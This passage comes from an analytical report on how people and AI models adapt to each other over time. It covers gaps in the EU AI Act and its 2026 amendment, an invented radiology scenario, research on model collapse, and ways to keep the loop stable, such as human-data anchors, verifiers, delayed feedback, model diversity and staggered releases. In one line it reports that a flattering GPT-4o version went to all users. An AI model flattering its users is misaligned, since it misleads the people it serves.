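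Under the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". This is the only part of the Act that comes close to covering society-wide drift, since it includes foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole". But the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If millions of people picked up the same habits of thought from models of ordinary ability, a developer could argue that the cause was the models' popularity, not advanced capability. A regulator could reply that the definition also mentions a model's reach.

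The table summarises these rules.

| Rule | What it examines | Baseline | How long it lasts | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | Biased outputs that return as inputs | None stated | While the system keeps learning | The system learns after release |
| Substantial modification | Changes to the system | The original assessment | From release onwards | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose |
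| Monitoring after release | The system's performance | The Act's own requirements | The system's lifetime | Signs that the system needs correcting |
| Incident reports | Separate harmful events | None | From release onwards | Death, serious harm or another listed event |
| Systemic risk | Risks from the most capable models | Left largely to the developer | The model's lifetime | The model counts as posing systemic risk |

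In every row, the main duty falls on the company that supplies the system or model, though another company can become the provider by making a substantial modification. None of these rules requires anyone to measure users before deployment, and without that baseline nobody could show later that the users had changed.

### Which duties apply now

The 2026 amendment entered into force on 27 July, a few days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The European Parliament and Council gave the lack of technical standards and of national authorities as reasons for the delay. This is the position in October 2026:

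| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 |
| Systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Other high-risk duties, for uses such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Other high-risk duties, for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The third row is puzzling. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the duties to monitor and to report incidents as applicable to some product-related systems since August. The amendment didn't postpone the chapter containing those duties, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see how a provider could be sure that the duties apply to it. Guidance on how to write a monitoring plan isn't due until September 2027.

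Many existing systems may escape the duties for longer. Under the amendment, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, a company could keep selling the same design for years without complying, even if its users change a great deal.

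The literacy duty is the only one in the table that concerns what people know, and the amendment weakened it. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support it without having to guarantee any particular level. AI literacy means understanding AI's uses and risks, so a doctor could have it and still be out of practice at reading scans.

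### Voluntary frameworks and China's rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds some of the detail that the law leaves out. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to the effects of co-adaptation, but the Code describes it as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, whereas a profession's judgement can narrow without anyone intending it. Signatories must also look for other risks to society, so the Code can cover slow effects, but it doesn't require anyone to measure a particular one. The European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having limited legal effect, although developers can rely on an approved one to show that they comply.

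The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Paz cites it as an example of the risk-based approach, but it is broader than the AI Act on this subject. It advises organisations to keep tracking unanticipated and emergent risks after release, and to collect feedback from users. An organisation that followed this advice seriously could discover that its staff were losing skills. But the framework is voluntary, sets no baseline or deadline, and lets each organisation decide which risks matter.

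AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on sudden disasters. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Gradual loss of skill would have trouble meeting most of these criteria. It isn't instantaneous, nobody has agreed how to measure it, and researchers dispute whether it is irremediable. A company has good reason to put its strictest controls where a single release could kill thousands of people, but someone else then has to watch for slower harms.

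China has gone further than the EU in regulating how a chatbot affects its user over time. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to step in if a user seemed addicted. It also required them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Another clause barred them from training models on users' conversations without separate consent, which would weaken one way that changes in people's behaviour feed back into the models. These duties concern each user and service separately, so they would not require a provider to act if all its users moved towards the same opinions while staying well below the level of addiction.

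### Three years in radiology

Trivedi and colleagues describe how a profession's judgement could narrow. Junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI has already marked, while their senior colleagues get out of practice and stop noticing the AI's errors. The doctors then confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from those confirmations.

To see which duty would apply, suppose this begins in the EU in January 2029, when all the postponed duties should be in force. Three companies supply almost every hospital with software that looks for tumours, and all three systems pass their assessments. But the systems tend to miss the same kinds of tumour, because the companies train them on similar scans. The numbers below are invented and show what happens to 1,000 patients with cancer.

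| | At the start | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the software misses | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, cancers that the radiologist finds | 80 | 30 |
| Cancers that both miss | 20 | 70 |
| Software's detection rate among cancers that someone found | 92% | 97% |

The software works as well as it did at the start, but the number of missed cancers has more than tripled. The last row shows how monitoring could make this look like progress. If a company checks its software against the hospitals' diagnoses, it counts only the cancers that someone found. At the start the software finds 900 of 980, and three years later it finds 900 of 930. Its apparent detection rate rises because radiologists now miss more of the cancers that the software misses. Some of these will be found when patients become ill, but perhaps only years later.

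The rule on feedback loops might apply, since the companies retrain their software on diagnoses that it has influenced. Whether it applies depends on whether yearly retraining counts as continuing to learn, and whether consistently missing certain tumours counts as bias. Even if a company complied fully by training only on biopsy results, this would not protect the radiologists' skills.

The rule on substantial modification almost certainly wouldn't apply, because the radiologists aren't part of the AI system and the companies announced their yearly updates in advance.

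Monitoring after release is more promising. A careful company would follow up patients and might notice that more cancers were being missed by both the software and the doctor. Nothing clearly requires the company to find out why, which would mean testing radiologists without the software. The duty to analyse interactions with other AI systems doesn't obviously help either, because the three systems never exchange data. They affect each other only through doctors who move between hospitals and teach one another.

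Incident reports could reveal part of the problem. A missed cancer can cause serious harm, and the software may have led to it indirectly. But each company has declared that its software misses one cancer in ten, so a single missed case looks like an expected failure. EU medical device law separately requires manufacturers to report significant increases in certain incidents, even when each incident is of an expected kind. If the cases were split evenly among three companies, each company's count would rise from about 7 missed cancers to about 23. That increase might have to be reported if the missed cancers were discovered and the hospitals reported them to the companies.

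The most relevant duty falls on the hospitals. Under the Act, they must assign the oversight of high-risk AI to people with the necessary competence and training, and the software's design must help those people stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A hospital whose radiologists can no longer catch the software's mistakes is arguably in breach. But it would need to test them to know, and the Act doesn't say how, how often or against what standard. Comparing them with radiologists elsewhere wouldn't reveal the problem, because the whole profession has declined.

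The systemic-risk duties probably don't apply, because software that only looks for tumours isn't a general-purpose model. So the companies and hospitals each have a duty that covers part of the problem, but nobody has a duty to check on radiologists as a profession.

If the same three years began now, the gaps would be wider. The Act's main duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be reduced.

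### How far existing duties could stretch

These gaps don't prove that the EU needs a new kind of law. In the radiology case, several existing duties come close to applying, and regulators could extend some of them through guidance, which can settle what a vague duty means but can't create one that the Act doesn't contain. For instance, the Commission has yet to publish its guidance on monitoring plans, and could use it to explain when a provider should look at how its users have changed.

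The 2026 amendment also gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, stronger powers to obtain evidence. It can order companies to give access to their systems, explain them and keep relevant data. It can also inspect their premises and appoint independent experts. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers have complained for years that only the companies have the data needed to track how users and models change each other, and a regulator may now be able to get some of it. But the office can use these powers only to enforce the Act, so the duties missing from the Act still matter.

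Another route is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess each year the risks they pose to areas such as public health and civic debate. They must also pay for an independent audit. When an AI system is part of such a platform, or is large enough to count as one, the European Parliament and Council treat these assessments as the starting point for examining it. These assessments are the closest EU law comes to a regular check on a whole population of users. But each company examines only its own service, so if three companies' chatbots had the same effect, it would be covered in three separate reports. A specialised tool for radiologists would never have enough users to qualify.

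Paz also somewhat overstates how rigid the rules are. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it became law eight months later. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, a use that had spread since the original Act. The EU can therefore react quickly to an obvious harm. But much of the amendment delays or lightens duties that companies had found burdensome, so quick revision doesn't always mean more protection.

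Trivedi and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm is dangerous, because by then people may depend on the technology too heavily to change it easily. This is a fair reason to start measuring early, but a weaker one for imposing a general duty to prevent society-wide drift, since a court would need to know what the company had to prevent. In the radiology case, the cause could be any of the three companies, the hospitals that cut training, or the medical schools. No company controls its rivals or the profession's habits, and a company could hardly be at fault for a change that would have happened without it. The AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with certain orders. Penalties that large require a duty the company can understand in advance.

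A general duty would also require someone to watch the population closely. To find out whether chatbots were changing what people believe, a regulator would need to know what people believed before and what they had discussed with their chatbots. Trivedi and colleagues themselves warn that predicting behaviour at scale involves observing people across parts of their lives they expect to keep separate. They also point out that open societies deliberately leave many disagreements about values unresolved.

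A regulator can check radiologists' judgement against biopsies without taking a view on anything controversial. There is no comparable check for political or moral opinions, so an official who ordered chatbots to restore the "right" amount of disagreement would be deciding which opinions the chatbots should promote. China's draft rules on human-like services sought to protect users from dependence, but also told providers to train models on data that reflects "core socialist values".

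## Ways to keep the coupled system stable

Developers can make the loop easier to correct without deciding which opinions are right. They can protect information that the loop hasn't changed, respond less strongly to each round of feedback, or avoid giving everyone the same model. They can also release changes gradually enough to measure their effects on people. Each remedy has drawbacks, and some can make the system less stable if developers use them badly.

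### Human data as an anchor

The simplest anchor is a store of human writing from before chatbots. *Position* (2025) points out that the leading AI companies have already collected such data. But a store from 2022 doesn't cover later events or discoveries, so developers also need new human text, which they can't reliably separate from AI text.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study what happens if nobody separates them. In their version of the bell-curve example, each round adds new samples, some from the true curve and some from the model's latest estimate, and the model then refits to everything collected so far. The estimate eventually reaches the truth if, and only if, this sum over all rounds is infinite:

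(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all the data)

Any fixed share of real data satisfies this, however small. With batches of equal size, the share can even fall towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share that falls like 1/ln(t), where t is the number of rounds, is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t falls too fast.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. The table shows how much the total data must grow to halve the squared error in the estimated centre.

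| AI-generated share of each new batch | Growth in data needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

In a result about bell curves, AI samples that make up less than 50 per cent of the data make the estimate worse but don't change how fast it improves with more data. About a third of recently published webpages are estimated to contain AI text, which would put the web below 50 per cent, if the result applies to language at all. Above 50 per cent, detecting AI samples becomes much more valuable. With a million samples, 90 to 95 per cent of them from AI, removing every AI sample would help as much as having about a thousand times as many real samples.

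The theorem assumes that the human curve never moves, so it doesn't cover cases where people's habits keep shifting towards the model's and human text is no longer a fixed reference point.

Paying people to write new text has become less reliable too. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers. Forty-four of these had noticed answers written by a language model, and six of those had kept such answers in their data without special treatment. Others may have missed them, since the most experienced researchers reported them more often. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in this survey. Supervised writing sessions would give cleaner data but cost much more per word.

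### Outside checks as an anchor

Developers can also check AI-generated data before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study the use of a verifier, which is a person or another model that accepts or rejects each generated example. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became clearer when a verifier filtered the output but degraded badly without one.

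In linear regression, however, repeated retraining moves the model's estimate to the verifier's own best estimate. Suppose the true value is 6 and the verifier's estimate is 7. A model that starts at 9 improves until it reaches 7, but one that starts at 6.2 gets worse as it moves toward 7. A stricter verifier of the same kind changes only how fast the model gets there.

A biopsy is therefore a better check than a second chatbot or doctors who have learned from the first chatbot. Users' ratings also act as a verifier, but they favour answers people like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that retraining on the outputs people prefer converges but loses variety, and that adding real data at each step helps keep the process stable.

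### Expiring memory and slower correction

Developers can add damping by letting saved notes expire. Suppose a chatbot deletes any note after 90 days unless the user mentions the subject again. An outdated preference or a passing suspicion then disappears without anyone having to notice it. The tests of memory systems indirectly support this, since some led models to rely on preferences that users had since changed.

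Expiry also deletes whatever people say only once. A user might mention every few weeks that milk worsens her colds, but report only once that her doctor disagreed. The chatbot would still store the misconception after the correction expired. A developer could make corrections last longer, but the software would have to detect them, and mistaken corrections would last longer too.

Developers can also make slower use of ratings, either by changing the model less each time or by waiting longer before they act. These have opposite effects on stability. Asking users a month later whether some advice worked should give better information than an immediate thumbs-up, but the answers describe a model that has since changed. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot weekly and removes a fraction k of the gap between its behaviour and what users want, as measured τ weeks earlier:

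new gap = gap − k × (gap τ weeks ago)

| Age of the ratings | Largest k that avoids any overshoot | k at which swings stop shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 100% | 200% |
| 1 week | 25% | 100% |
| 4 weeks | 8% | 35% |
| 12 weeks | 3% | 13% |

A developer who waits for better ratings must therefore also make smaller changes. If the ratings are four weeks old and k is 8 per cent, closing nine tenths of a steady gap takes 17 weeks. That delay may be acceptable when a model is slightly too cautious, but not when it encourages people to act on delusions. For serious problems, developers need a separate way to restore the old version immediately.

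### Models that make different mistakes

The number of models matters less than how different their errors are. If three models each get one answer in ten wrong and their errors are independent, all three fail together on one question in 1,000, but if half of each model's errors come from a shared source, that rises to about one in 20.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models withstand repeated retraining better than one. They divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each of ten rounds, they pooled the text the copies had generated, shuffled it and divided it equally for the next round. They then measured how well the models predicted real text.

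A single model did best at first, because it had all the data. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best, while 16 began poorly and improved. Having several models still helped when Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round. The benefit grew with larger models, because a single larger model deteriorated faster.

Part of the benefit may come simply from training each model less. Each of the 16 models trained on a sixteenth of the text per round, so it took fewer steps away from its pretrained state. Training a single model on the same small amount of text per round would show how much of the benefit came from this.

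The drawback is that each model has less data to train on, or that companies duplicate work if each collects its own. Models from different companies may also differ little except in branding. Hodel and West gave their models separate pieces of text to begin with, but real companies train on much of the same web. Even models that do differ won't help someone who consults only one, at least until text from the others reaches that person or their model.

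### Designing mutual adaptation

Limiting adaptation also limits its benefits, such as the accuracy gains in Glickman and Sharot's dots task. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, argue that training on human ratings treats people as fixed. They suggest that the best results may come from partners who learn from each other, like a chess grandmaster working with an engine. If they are right, developers should decide how people and models adapt to each other instead of trying to prevent that adaptation.

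Their method lets both partners change but gives each a budget for how far it may move from its starting behaviour:

penalty = λ × max(0, distance moved − budget)

The distance measures how much the partner's way of choosing actions has changed. A partner within its budget incurs no penalty, and λ rises for as long as the partner exceeds that budget. This could limit drift while still letting the partner learn.

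Li and Song tested the method on a navigation task in an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. The AI moved through the grid but saw only the 3 × 3 area around it. Its partner saw the whole map and sent short messages, such as a direction or a number. Each pair had 80 steps to reach the goal. Pairs that adapted to each other succeeded in 85.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI adapted.

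The "human" partner was a neural network that garbled 5 per cent of its message symbols and sometimes changed its messaging after input from the AI or an automated instructor. Li and Song acknowledge that they used simulated partners and haven't studied long-term adaptation.

Even within the simulation, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mutual adaptation. The weaker version also lacked the instructor, the system for learning new messages, and a component that translated between the partners' internal representations. Any of these could explain some of the 15-point difference. The best of the paper's 15 variants of the method succeeded in only 15.6 per cent of attempts, which is hard to reconcile with 85.5 per cent unless the conditions were very different.

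The result is a reason to try the idea with people, but it is weak evidence about users of a deployed chatbot. A researcher can penalise a simulated partner for changing too much, whereas a developer can influence a real person only by changing the product, and someone would first have to decide how much influence is acceptable.

### What guarantees stability in a model of mutualism

In ecology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both species. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, applies the idea to people and AI, and proves that they can reach a stable equilibrium from any starting point. The model describes each person and AI system by its physical security, trust and social legitimacy, and adds a measure of development for the AI systems. All these quantities, written together as x, follow one equation:

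rate of change of x = b − Ax − νx³

Here b is outside support, and the cubic term limits growth. The matrix A is the sum of damping, governance and penalties for conflict, minus mutual benefit.

The guarantee depends on A being positive definite, which means that restraint outweighs mutual reinforcement in every combination of the variables. Chakraborty assumes this condition but doesn't show that real societies meet it. The equation also makes the whole system move toward higher values of a single shared measure of coexistence, which rules out permanent cycles, but real users, companies and governments want different things.

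A shared measure also requires symmetry, so that AI development helps people exactly as much as people's welfare helps AI. A two-variable version, without the cubic term, shows why this matters:

people's welfare changes at the rate 1 − H + mR

AI development changes at the rate 1 − R + mH

If m is 0.5, both settle at 2. If m is 1.1, both grow without limit, but governance that adds 0.5 to each side's damping makes them settle at 2.5. A stable equilibrium isn't necessarily good for people. If m is 0.5 but AI development harms people, so the first rate becomes 1 − H − 0.5R, the system still settles, with AI at 1.2 and people at 0.4, less than the 1 they would have had without AI.

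Chakraborty also claims that an equilibrium exists even when A isn't positive definite, because the cubic term prevents endless growth. The proof needs that term for every variable, but the model introduces it only for AI development. The main stability theorem doesn't depend on this step.

A separate simulation by Chakraborty has several possible outcomes, so it can't meet the condition that guarantees a single equilibrium. Of its starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7.0 per cent to a state with little benefit for either side. These figures depend on which starting points Chakraborty chose, so they aren't probabilities. Moderate governance gave a coexistence index of 0.99, compared with 0.32 for no governance and 0.35 for too much. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model rather than measurements of real societies.

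### Staggered releases

OpenAI moved all its users to the flattering version of GPT-4o within two days, which left no similar group on the old version for comparison. A company could instead choose at random who gets a new version first. News, seasons and rival products would affect both groups, so a lasting difference between them would probably come from the release. A changing mix of users could explain the difference in Qiu and colleagues' study of version changes, but random assignment would rule out that explanation.

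The later group has to wait for any improvement, so urgent safety fixes should go to everyone at once. The comparison also understates the effect if early users influence their friends in the later group. Assigning whole towns or workplaces to the same group reduces this spillover, but the study then needs many of them.

A staggered release also doesn't measure the slow half of the loop if the next model is trained on text from both groups. Researchers could measure that half by training two small models, one on each group's writing, and comparing them.

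Han and colleagues suggest randomised tests that compare the effects of promoting engagement with those of promoting diversity. They also ask how short experiments can help predict long-run change, which would require measuring both people and models repeatedly.

### A practical monitoring study

Suppose 40 hospital departments with ten doctors each plan to introduce a diagnostic chatbot. Twenty departments, chosen at random, get access now, and the other 20 get it after a year. Every doctor takes the same tests before anyone gets access and every three months afterwards. The tests use old cases that have confirmed diagnoses and that neither the doctors nor the chatbot has seen.

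| What the study measures | How |
|---|---|
| Skill | Accuracy on 20 cases without AI |
| Error | Share of deliberately wrong AI suggestions that doctors accept in a further set of cases |
| Variety | How often two doctors who both get a case wrong choose the same wrong diagnosis |
| Changes in the model | Accuracy and variety of each new version's answers to a fixed, secret set of cases |

The last row would show drift that a comparison between doctors and the current model could miss. For the model's other writing, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* recommends watching for fewer distinct word sequences and worse results on rare subjects, and returning to an earlier version when such signs appear.

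The hospitals should agree on a rule before they see any results. For example, if unaided accuracy falls at least 3 points further in the early group than in the later group on two consecutive tests, they could postpone the later group's access and give the early group regular sessions without AI. Evidence of immediate harm to patients would stop the study at once.

A study of this size could support such a rule. If doctors average 80 per cent, departments' true averages typically differ by 3 points and doctors within a department typically differ by 5, the estimated difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Chance would produce a fall of at least 3 points in fewer than 2 per cent of single tests, while a true fall of 5 points would produce one about nine times in ten. The rule uses the size of the fall because tests every three months would be too infrequent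 to detect the slowing recovery that can precede instability.

The study would probably understate the harm, because doctors in the later group may use chatbots at home and the tests give everyone practice that doctors elsewhere don't get. The comparison also ends after a year, when the later group gains access, unless some departments agree to wait longer.

An independent university or public health institute should hold the data. Hospitals would keep their patient records and supply old cases with identifying details removed. The company would provide a dated log of model versions and receive only group results. It should not see the test cases, because it could train on them. Managers should not see individual scores, because doctors would then have good reason to refuse the tests or cheat.

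Doctors would need to know what the study records and be free to leave without their employer finding out. An ethics committee would have to decide whether using the old cases requires patients' consent. Conversations with the chatbot may contain details about current patients, so the study should record how often doctors use it but not what they write. If researchers need some of the text to explain a result, they should seek separate permission and delete the text by a fixed date. They could not go back to it if a problem appeared years later, but they could keep the anonymous test scores for comparison.
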